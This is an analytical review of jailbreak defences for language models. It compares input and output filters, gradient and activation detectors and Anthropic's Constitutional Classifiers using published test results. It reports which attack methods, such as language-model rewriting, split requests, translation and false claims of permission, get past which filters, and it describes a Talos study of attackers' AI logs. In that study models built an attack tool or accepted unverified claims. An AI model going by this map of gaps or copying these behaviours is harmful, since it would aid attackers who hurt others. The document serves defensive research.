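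The two models in this version have 86 million and 22 million parameters. Llama Guard 4 is about 140 times the size of the larger one. Both models read up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends splitting longer prompts and checking the parts in parallel. On a data-centre chip, checking 512 tokens takes the larger model 92 milliseconds and the smaller one 19, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*.

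The same document shows how much a detector's performance depends on its threshold. The first version of Prompt Guard scored 0.987 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect. But when Meta set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless prompts were flagged, the detector caught 21.2% of the attacks. The larger of the new models scored only slightly higher, at 0.998, but caught 97.5% of the attacks at the same false positive rate. Meta attributes the gain to a training penalty for overconfident mistakes on harmless prompts. The test set was private, and Meta warns that attackers may find ways around the detector and that results vary between applications.

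A detector like Meta's Prompt Guard should work best against instruction override, and Meta also names DAN prompts among its targets. It should do worse against persuasion, new fictional settings and translated requests, which need not tell the model to ignore anything. Meta changed how Prompt Guard splits text into tokens so that extra spaces and broken-up words confuse it less, but this addresses only the simplest forms of obfuscation. Its success against optimised suffixes probably depends on how closely they resemble those in its training data.

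### General models that apply a written policy

An operator can also give a general-purpose model the moderation rules and ask whether a message breaks them. A reasoning model works through the question in writing before it gives a verdict. It might decode a disguised passage, identify the request and compare it with the rules. Xin and colleagues included GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3 among their detectors, without training either for the task. They expected o3's reasoning to help it judge a prompt by its meaning rather than its surface form.

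When a general language model screens text against a written policy, the operator can change the policy by editing the document, without new training data. In principle, this method can catch attacks from all four families, including codes that a small classifier can't read. Requests that depend on an unverifiable claim, such as being a security tester, remain hard to judge. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 may be open to prompt injection because it is a language model reading text that an attacker wrote, and the same is true of a general model.

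The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A strong model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning about a message that a small classifier could clear in a fraction of a second. OpenAI limits the computation by checking the topic first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fast classifier in OpenAI's system determines whether a message concerns biology, and a more computationally intensive one examines only the messages that do.

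A small model can detect jailbreaks better than a much larger one. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) compared moderators on 14,038 conversations, some of them multi-turn jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the existing systems, but the team's own, much smaller detector had an F1 score of 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than Claude's, and half the false positive rate. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one measure. The small detector had the advantage of being trained for this task, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

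### Detectors that read the model's internals

A chat model's internal computations may indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, so some detectors examine those computations.

GradSafe, described in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, uses gradients. The software pairs the user's message with an agreeable opening such as "Sure" and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. For harmful requests, the changes in certain parameters tend to point in a similar direction. GradSafe averages this direction over known harmful prompts and scores a new message x by its similarity to the average:

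S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g_unsafe)

Here ∇L is the gradient for the new message, limited to those parameters, and g_unsafe is the average gradient for harmful prompts. A score near 1 means the two gradients point in almost the same direction.

The calculation takes one backward pass through the model and generates no text, but it requires the model's weights. How well it detects attacks also depends heavily on the model. In tests on multi-turn attacks, the detector separated attacks from real harmless conversations moderately well on Llama 3.1 8B but hardly better than chance on Qwen2.5 7B.

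Activation probes are simpler than separate classifiers. A probe multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to score harmfulness. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

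Detectors of both kinds should catch attacks that leave the model's recognition of harm intact, such as persona prompts that suppress refusal. They should also catch plain requests with suffixes, unless the suffix outweighs the request in the model's internal processing, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found with GCG. Obfuscated requests are harder to detect, because a request that looks like a harmless coding task to the model may look harmless to the detector too. A probe that keeps reading while the model writes may still catch the attack, since signs of harmfulness can reappear during the answer.

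### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that combines several of these ideas. Anthropic designed it to stop universal jailbreaks that could help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions, so a filter can be useful even if it occasionally lets an answer through.

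The team began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals but forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of every kind on the list. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, put some of them into known jailbreak formats and had a model invent further attacks. They trained two classifiers on the results and a large collection of harmless text. To cover a new danger, they can rewrite the list and generate new data.

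One classifier screens the user's message. Its training included requests to set up a secret code with the model, because an encoded answer could get past the output check. The other classifier estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold, so users can read the answer as it is written.

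Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports included all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and none included more than five answers at full detail.

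The most successful participants mostly reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, or got very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

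The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too strict for release. The team then built a version that needed less computation, using a smaller model, a longer list of permitted content and a focus on chemical weapons. They tested it with automated attacks that used techniques it had not been trained on. The protected model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%.

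Readers can easily mistake the best figures from the two systems for results from a single system. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few added refusals faced only automated attacks. When the team applied the improved method to the original, wider list of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Sharma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the filter, giving it written instructions instead of training it. In one variant it reasoned step by step, and in another it received 32 examples. Every variant blocked fewer attacks than the trained classifiers, refused more harmless traffic and cost more to run.

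### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a request through a longer text, where the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others had the model replace sensitive terms, so the output classifier couldn't interpret the answer without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes. Replaced terms look much more suspicious when the classifier also has the instruction to replace them.

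Reading prompts and answers together increased the system's computation by 50%, so the team divided the work into two stages. A detector that needs little computation checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The first detector can be weak and oversensitive because its false alarms use some extra computation but don't block anyone.

In the final version, the first detector is an activation probe on the chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training it posed a problem because each label applies to a whole exchange, while a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. An ordinary training method would teach the probe to be half suspicious of every such opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give the position t in each exchange a weight

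wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the average score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a correspondingly large correction.

If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

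z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The two detectors work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the other detector, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe sent on therefore led to a refusal.

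The team paid people to attack four designs. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight target questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Compute is measured relative to a system with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
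| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses far less compute. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on one jailbreak. At the rate found for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final version refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, although far less than the 0.38% reported in 2025.

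Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in half the normal detail. But elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the single high-risk jailbreak seems to meet that definition. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

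### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the flagged text. The system withholds the message from the model, or stops the answer and shows a standard refusal. Blocking is the safest response to a correct flag, but it annoys users the most when the flag is wrong. An attacker also learns that the attempt failed, which helps them choose the next one.

A system can examine flagged text more closely instead of blocking it immediately, as Anthropic's two-stage design does. Jain and colleagues suggest having another model paraphrase prompts that a perplexity filter flags. Paraphrasing should preserve an ordinary request but disrupt a suffix that depends on exact tokens. When the filter flags an ordinary request by mistake, the user then loses some precision instead of the whole answer.

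A service may also warn the user, so that someone with a legitimate purpose can rephrase. It can review accounts that are flagged repeatedly. Jain and colleagues propose using perplexity flags to help identify malicious users, and Meta suggests using Prompt Guard's flags in the same way. This could work well against automated searches, but the provider has to link the messages to one person, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

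Another option is to send the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards did this with some requests, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A harmless user whose message triggers the safeguard can still get an answer, so the operator can use a more sensitive filter than one that blocks requests outright. An attacker who gets past the weaker model's refusals gets only the help that model can provide. The method therefore works better against dangers that come from a new model's additional abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, than against harmful content that an older model could write just as well.

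## Experiments that test jailbreaks against filters

Most published success rates for jailbreaks come from models tested without filters. Xin and colleagues ran well-known attacks against models and filters together. They collected harmful requests from five public benchmarks, removed those that meant nearly the same thing, and kept 417 in ten categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic to see whether a filter reacts to harm or just to a sensitive subject.

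### Ten attacks, seven models and six filters

Nine of the ten attacks were single-turn: TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, DrAttack, DeepInception, CodeChameleon, ReNeLLM and Adaptive, which combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. The tenth, Crescendo, is a multi-turn attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful one. The targets were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each answer served the harmful goal.

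Two of the six filters, OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard 3, check for harmful content. Prompt Guard and InjecGuard check for the phrasing of attacks, and GradSafe examines a model's gradients. The sixth was the reasoning model o3, which classified whether a text described harmful behaviour.

The table shows some of the results, in per cent. The last three columns give the pass rate for each filter.

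| Attack | Target | Success without filters | Passed OpenAI's tool | Passed Llama Guard | Passed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Mistral 7B | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP | Mistral 7B | 98 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | Mistral 7B | 98 | 37 | 13 | 5 |
| DrAttack | Mistral 7B | 67 | 29 | 26 | 2 |
| CodeChameleon | GPT-4 Turbo | 54 | 47 | 21 | 1 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4o | 76 | 39 | 3 | 1 |
| PAIR | GPT-4o | 54 | 50 | 48 | 4 |
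| Crescendo | GPT-4o | 43 | 23 | 4 | 1 |

TAP succeeded on 98% of requests to Mistral 7B, but only 8% of its prompts got past Llama Guard. Adaptive succeeded more often against the unprotected model, but five of the six filters caught all of its attacks. The sixth, GradSafe, missed 22%.

With other attacks, detection depends heavily on the filter. OpenAI's tool flagged 1% of the CodeChameleon prompts sent to GPT-4 Turbo, while o3 flagged 97%. OpenAI's tool flagged 53% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, but nearly half of the attacks still passed both its prompt and answer checks.

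Some entries in the paper's tables can't be right. On GPT-4 Turbo, for example, Llama Guard supposedly flagged 92% of ReNeLLM's prompts and let 21% of them pass. Errors of this size could explain small differences between entries, but not the gap between 98% and 8%.

### Does at least one filter catch every attack?

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. Prompt Guard's results alone would support this, since it flagged at least 94% of the prompts in almost every test. But it also flagged 100% of the harmless requests, so its high detection rate is not evidence that the attacks are easy to distinguish from harmless requests.

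This result is probably due to how the researchers set up Prompt Guard. The model gives one probability that a text is a jailbreak and another that it is an injection, and the researchers added the two. Looking for injections makes most sense with text from third parties, such as web pages, where an instruction is suspicious in itself. It makes less sense with a user's messages to a chatbot, because ordinary requests are also instructions.

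Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same model in *JailbreakRadar* and found that it missed 85% of PAIR's prompts and 90% of TAP's, almost the reverse of the result in Xin and colleagues' tables.

The next table gives the share of plain requests, with no jailbreak, that each filter flagged in Xin and colleagues' tests, in per cent.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests on the same topics flagged |
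|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tool | 77 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96 | 6 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 |
| o3 | 99 | 14 |
| Prompt Guard | 100 | 100 |

Without Prompt Guard, the conclusion depends mainly on the results for o3. No attack got more than 9% of its prompts past o3 on any model, so the conclusion still holds, but only with a filter that flags one in seven harmless requests on sensitive topics.

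An operator who wants a false positive rate of 6% or less on such topics can't use it, which leaves OpenAI's tool, Llama Guard and InjecGuard. Each of these let through about half of the PAIR prompts sent to GPT-4o. Llama Guard also passed 28% of TAP's prompts to GPT-4o and 17% of DrAttack's. Combining two or three of these filters might catch more, but the paper doesn't give rates for combinations.

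Counting an attack as detected if any of six filters catches it also favours the filters, because an operator has to choose which filters to run before knowing which attack will come. Running all six would block nearly every request, including all the harmless ones.

Comparing Llama Guard and o3 as filters only on plain requests would show most of o3's drawbacks but little of its benefit. On those requests, o3 catches only three percentage points more of the harmful ones than Llama Guard and wrongly flags eight points more of the harmless ones. Against PAIR on GPT-4o, however, it cuts the pass rate from 48% to 4%.

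### How many of the passing prompts worked?

Some attacks pass a filter but fail to obtain a harmful answer. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both the share of attacks on a protected system that pass the filter and the share that pass it and obtain a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues define success in the second way, but their main tables give only the pass rate and the success rate measured without filters.

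Those two figures still put limits on the real success rate. If A is the success rate without filters and P is the pass rate, the share S of prompts that both pass and succeed must satisfy:

max(0, A + P − 1) ≤ S ≤ min(A, P)

For TAP on Mistral 7B with Llama Guard, this puts S between 6% and 8%, so the filter stopped most of the successful attacks. For PAIR on GPT-4o with the same filter, S could be anywhere between 2% and 48%, so Llama Guard might have stopped nearly all of the successful attacks or hardly any.

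In some cases, most of the prompts that got past a filter did not jailbreak the model. DeepInception succeeded on only 5% of requests to GPT-4o, but 26% of its prompts passed OpenAI's moderation tool, so at least four in five of the prompts that passed must have failed as attacks.

The paper's examples show what can get past OpenAI's tool. In one, a PAIR prompt used code names to ask for a drink containing a banned ingredient, and GPT-4o replied with a cocktail recipe based on elderflower liqueur and absinthe. The tool flagged neither the prompt nor the answer, though the answer contained little harmful content. In two others, GPT-4o wrote articles promoting conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks and 5G. Xin and colleagues list sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment among the tool's categories, none of which clearly covers misinformation. A filter may therefore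 miss harmful content because its rules don't include it.

Pass rates were higher on the two Llama models, possibly because these models refused more often and an output filter has no reason to flag a refusal. This explanation is simpler than Xin and colleagues' inference that jailbreaks that work on the Llama models are harder to notice. Llama Guard flagged 6% of Llama 2's answers to PAIR and 76% of Mistral's, but PAIR had succeeded on only 25% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 94% for Mistral.

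Measuring S directly requires a judge, which can introduce errors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used a language model as its judge, which refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Of these, 197 were answers to one attack written in fluent language, and 152 of those 197 were successful jailbreaks. Counting the ungraded answers as failures would have understated that attack's success by 7 to 9 percentage points against each defence.

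### Fixed attacks, older models and Crescendo

Xin and colleagues ran each attack as its inventors had published it. None of the attacks was designed to evade the filters, and searches such as TAP and AutoDAN were built to find prompts that worked on the model alone. Someone attacking a real chatbot would see which messages the filter blocked and could keep rewriting them until one got through. The low pass rates therefore apply to fixed attacks. The researchers also say that a limited budget kept them from trying large numbers of queries.

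The models were small or fairly old when the paper appeared in December 2025. GPT-4 Turbo dated from November 2023 and this version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Their size and age matter less for attacks with a fixed template, because an input filter receives much the same text whichever model is targeted. PAIR and TAP generate new prompts in response to each model's refusals, so using them against a newer model might produce prompts that are easier or harder to detect.

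The results also don't show that single-turn attacks are unusually easy to detect. On GPT-4o, an average of 13% of attacks by Crescendo, a multi-turn method, passed the six filters, the lowest of any attack. On GPT-4 Turbo, the average was 14%, and only Adaptive's was lower. Llama Guard flagged 95% or 96% of Crescendo's inputs, depending on the model, but few of the answers.

The test may have favored the filters, because they seem to have examined the finished conversation. A filter that reads one message at a time would have less context, and if it flags only the last message, the user has already received the earlier answers. Still, the results don't support the idea that spreading an attack over several turns is enough to hide it.

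### JailbreakRadar

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories. They then added eight defences, first separately and then all together. Seven screen text, including Prompt Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool, a perplexity filter and three generations of Llama Guard. The eighth, a self-reminder, is an instruction to the model to respond responsibly. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 94.84% of a sample of 640.

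Unlike a pass rate, the figures below count only attacks that obtained a harmful answer. They are average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Source of the prompt | No defence | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Handwritten persona | 62 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Adaptive | Handwritten template and search | 87 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Handwritten prompts and search | 70 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
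| GPTFuzzer | Mutated handwritten prompts | 58 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| GCG | Suffix search | 57 | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| Zulu | Translation | 30 | 29 | 24 | 4 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 64 | 56 | 33 | 16 |
| TAP | Rewriting by a language model | 65 | 59 | 38 | 19 |
| DrAttack | Split request and synonyms | 63 | 57 | 41 | 36 |

Handwritten attacks, and searches that start from them, often succeeded when there were no defences but almost never when all eight defences were in place. Prompt Guard alone was enough to stop them. Chu and colleagues explain that these attacks draw on a small set of familiar prompts, so their wording follows patterns that a detector can learn. Xu and colleagues compared the designs of published attacks and likewise noted that those guided by people tend to reuse fixed patterns and structures.

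Attacks that don't start from a familiar prompt did better. PAIR, TAP, DrAttack and COLD-Attack succeeded 16% to 36% of the time against all eight defences. Prompt Guard barely affected them, which suggests that it did not flag everything in this study.

The perplexity filter stopped most of the requests in Zulu and most of the GCG suffixes, whose success rate fell from 57% to 9%, but it had no effect on PAIR or TAP. OpenAI's moderation tool never lowered an attack's average success rate by more than eight percentage points. It had done much better in Xin and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they used a newer version and a different set of requests.

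The choice of questions probably affects the remaining success rates too. Some of the 16 categories cover activities that many people would not call dangerous, such as political campaigning or failing to disclose the use of AI. Without any attack, the models answered 86% and 94% of the questions in those two categories, compared with 42% of all questions. Such requests contain little that a filter would flag, so some of the success that PAIR and TAP retained may come from fairly mild questions.

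Chu and colleagues measured how often attacks passed the defences and how often they succeeded, but not how often the defences blocked harmless users. Combining eight defences could produce many false alarms, especially if each tends to flag different harmless messages. The last column therefore shows that a defender can stop most of these attacks, but not whether ordinary users would tolerate the false alarms.

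The team also repeated its tests every two weeks for seven months in 2024. When OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a new version that February, every attack except PAIR became less successful, and the handwritten ones largely stopped working.

### Llama Guard 4 on the same attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer filter, Llama Guard 4, on many of the JailbreakRadar attacks. It detected 69% to 73% of them, depending on which of three weakly protected models they targeted. The table gives detection rates, in per cent, for some of these attacks. An attack counts as detected if the filter flags the prompt or the answer, but Prompt Guard reads only prompts. For attacks that adapt to their target, the figures are for Vicuna 7B.

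| Attack | Prompt Guard | OpenAI's tool | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 100 | 55 | 49 |
| Developer Mode | 100 | 40 | 65 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 51 | 73 |
| GCG | 60 | 46 | 76 |
| PAIR | 33 | 49 | 62 |
| TAP | 33 | 39 | 56 |

Llama Guard 4 caught every request in Base64 but only half of the attacks that used AIM, a persona from 2023. Prompt Guard caught all of the AIM attacks and none of the Base64 requests. An operator could cover both kinds of attack by running the two filters together, but neither filter reliably caught PAIR or TAP.

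Llama Guard 4 may have got its perfect score on Base64 by flagging anything written that way, rather than by recognising harmful requests. The study didn't test this. Its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, 100 of them rewritten as role-play, and none were in Base64.

Chang and colleagues also built their own system, in which language models compare each message with a collection of known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of attack methods from research papers. It detected 93% to 94% of the attacks overall, including every AIM and Developer Mode prompt, but only 77% of PAIR's and 83% of TAP's on Vicuna. The familiar prompts are easy for it to detect because its collection may already contain close copies.

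In another test, the system started with an empty collection of attack prompts and added each one that it missed at first but caught by checking the model's answer. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of about 90 attack prompts. An attacker who reuses a method therefore gives this kind of defence the examples it needs to detect that method.

These results fit those of JailbreakRadar, but the two teams share several members and used many of the same attacks, so the agreement is not fully independent.

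### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter that performs well in a balanced test can still be wrong most of the time in use. Xin and colleagues tested equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and Llama Guard sorted 95% of them correctly. Suppose instead that a service receives a million messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks. With a detection rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 6%:

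- True flags: 1,000 × 0.96 = 960
- False flags: 999,000 × 0.06 = 59,940
- All flags: 60,900

Only about 1.6% of the flagged messages are attacks. If the service blocks every flagged message, it blocks more than 60 harmless ones for each attack.

Filters should wrongly flag less than 6% of harmless requests in real traffic, because that figure comes from requests chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. The mistakes in the study included flagging a request for a history of bomb technology and another for a poem about the Holocaust. Most involved physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. People rarely ask about these topics in ordinary chatbot conversations.

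On Chang and colleagues' ordinary harmless prompts, the false positive rate was 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's tool. The next table applies three pairs of measured rates to the same million messages.

| | Llama Guard 3, sensitive topics | o3, sensitive topics | Llama Guard 4, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96% | 99% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 14% | 0.1% |
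| Attacks flagged | 960 | 990 | 720 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 59,940 | 139,860 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 1.6% | 0.7% | 42% |

The filters can't be ranked from these columns because the first two detection rates are for plain harmful requests and the third is for jailbreaks. The 0.1% false alarm rate is also uncertain, since it amounts to one false alarm in 1,000 prompts.

Even a small share of sensitive conversations changes the result. If 2% of harmless messages concern sensitive topics, and the filter wrongly flags 6% of those and 0.1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is about 0.22%. The service then flags nearly 2,200 harmless messages along with the 720 attacks. More than half of those false alarms come from the sensitive messages, whose senders would include historians, nurses and people worried about a friend. An average over all users can therefore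 understate how often a filter wrongly flags people who have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

A better filter may also be slower and more expensive. Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds to check a sample, while o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost just under one cent, or about $9,600 per million conversations. They tested Crescendo conversations, so short messages should cost less, but even a few seconds' delay is noticeable in a chat.

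### Crude filters and lost answers

Hong and colleagues measured how defences affect ordinary tasks as well as attacks. They tested nine defences, including two simple filters, on the models described earlier. One filter checks the model's answer for forbidden phrases and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds any. The other removes suspicious words, such as "bomb" and "kill", from the prompt.

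The researchers gave the protected models 100 harmless multiple-choice questions to measure how much the protection reduced their accuracy. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent and the change in accuracy on these questions in percentage points. Hosted models are again those accessed through a provider's interface.

| Defence | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in accuracy |
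|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output phrase filter | Hosted | 26.5 | 2.7 | −60.6 |
| Back-translation | Hosted | 26.5 | 4.6 | −78.5 |
| Input word filter | Hosted | 26.6 | 9.9 | −69.0 |
| JailGuard | Hosted | 26.6 | 16.5 | −18.2 |
| SmoothLLM | Hosted | 26.5 | 22.8 | −2.8 |
| PrimeGuard | Open | 37.9 | 6.9 | −4.0 |
| GradSafe | Open | 38.3 | 36.8 | −3.0 |

The output phrase filter stopped about nine in ten of the successful attacks, but accuracy fell from 89.2% to 28.6%, not much better than guessing among four options. Most of the loss came from refusals. A filter that replaced every answer with a refusal would cut attack success to zero, so the 2.7% attack success rate means little without the accuracy figure. It is also weak evidence about modern moderation models, which don't rely on a list of phrases.

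A defence can do similar damage without refusing, so counting refusals alone can miss most of the harm. Back-translation infers a possible prompt from the model's answer and uses it in place of the original. It raised the refusal rate on the multiple-choice questions by only 5.3 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 78.5 points, presumably because the reconstructed prompt often lost the question or its answer options.

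Some of the attacks had more opportunity to adapt than in Xin and colleagues' study. Attacks that search by trial and error, such as GPTFuzzer and TAP, received the protected system's replies and could change their prompts in response. However, they had few tries, so they could adapt only a little.

The attacks that best withstood the defences also differed from those in JailbreakRadar. On the hosted models, attacks that use a second language model to write their prompts had an average success rate of 9.4% with defences in place, compared with 14.6% for other attacks. Part of the difference is due to CodeChameleon, which uses a fixed disguise and was not among the JailbreakRadar attacks. An attack with a fixed form can still be hard to stop if the defence checks for something else.

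PrimeGuard shows that strong protection need not reduce a model's usefulness as much as the crude filters do. It assesses the risk of each request before deciding how the model handles it. On the five small open models, it cut attack success from 37.9% to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by only four points. The phrase filter cut attack success further on the same models, to 2.5%, but lowered accuracy by 34 points. PrimeGuard did more damage on two sets of open-ended tasks, where the models followed instructions less well and their scores fell by 11.7 and 9.9 points.

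## Why the disguise or the answer gives an attack away, and when it does not

Filters stopped some of the attacks in these experiments almost completely and barely affected others. Explaining the difference requires a definition of brittleness that distinguishes the two kinds of attack.

### A definition of brittle

An attack is brittle if it is effective against the model alone but fails once the operator adds an independent check. Let A be the attack's success rate on the model alone, and let S be the share of the same requests for which the attack passes the check and still obtains a harmful answer. The attack then keeps a share

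R = S / A

of its successes. A brittle attack has a high A and an R near zero. An attack with a low A is simply weak, whatever the filter does. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for either number, so brittleness is a matter of degree.

Whether an attack is caught also depends on the filter. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the AIM persona succeeded 62% of the time on unprotected models. Prompt Guard cut this to 0% (R = 0), while Llama Guard 3 cut it only to 33% (R = 53%). For PAIR, 88% of successes got past Prompt Guard and 52% got past Llama Guard 3. A low R is only meaningful if the filter also lets harmless messages through, because a filter that flags every message gives every attack an R of zero.

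*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices can cover. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that the chance of every layer failing at once is tiny only if the layers fail independently. A filter that runs as separate software may still have holes in the same places as the chat model if both were trained on much the same examples.

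The argument that single-turn jailbreaks tend to be brittle has four premises:

1. The attacker puts the whole request in one message, where a filter can examine it.
2. Whatever misleads the model, such as an improbable string, a stock phrase or an encoding, leaves marks in that message.
3. The attacker needs an answer that is readable, and an output filter can read it too.
4. A message that deceives both the model and the filter costs more to find than one that deceives either alone.

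If all four hold, most attacks that beat a model alone should fail against the whole system. This conclusion can still hold with some exceptions, because a filter has two chances to catch an attack. It can detect the attack from a plain answer even if the prompt is well disguised, or from a crude disguise even if the answer would have looked harmless.

### A whole request without its purpose

A single-turn attacker has only one message, so an input filter can read the same request as the model. This fits Ha and colleagues' finding that Llama Guard flagged more of their multi-turn attacks after they had packed each one into a single message.

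But a message can contain the whole request and still hide its purpose. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt histories and other files from people who appeared to be using AI for attacks or fraud. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these files on the computers that run them. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

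Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Many users simply said they had permission or owned the equipment. Some described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Others split a project over several sessions and files, so that no single request showed what the parts were for. The operators of an automated toolkit called Hephaestus divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents and described the tasks in neutral terms. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

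The models did object in several other cases, with mixed results.

| Project | What the user claimed | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding targets with traffic | It was for testing the protection of a home network | Built the tool, then objected repeatedly as the real use became clear |
| Bulk mailing to old address lists | The addresses belonged to former users of the sender's own site | Called the plan close to phishing, then accepted the claim |
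| Tests of Brazilian websites | The user owned the site or server | Refused one exploit without written permission, but ran password attacks in other conversations |
| A novice's search for security flaws | It was for a bug bounty | Often asked for proof, but sometimes went ahead when the user repeated the claim |

In the mailing case, some of the evidence against the user's claim was in the conversation. The address lists carried the names of unrelated products, which the model had already discussed. After the user claimed the addresses, the model suggested that the names were only labels chosen by the user's team. A separate check with no task to complete for the user might have detected the contradiction. In the first case, the evidence came later, when the user turned out to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The basic tool existed by then, and a filter reading only the opening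 request would have had little evidence of misuse.

The logs are weak evidence of how often single-turn jailbreaks get past filters. They mostly record long sessions in which an agent ran commands and edited files over many turns. Talos collected them from people who had carelessly left them exposed, and couldn't calculate a success rate because it had no count of all attempts. The analysis doesn't establish which filters, if any, were running. For one operation, the researchers had configuration files but no conversation. Some users may also have been doing legitimate work. One had a real bug-bounty engagement, with written limits on what to test, and produced more than 40 findings with the model's full cooperation.

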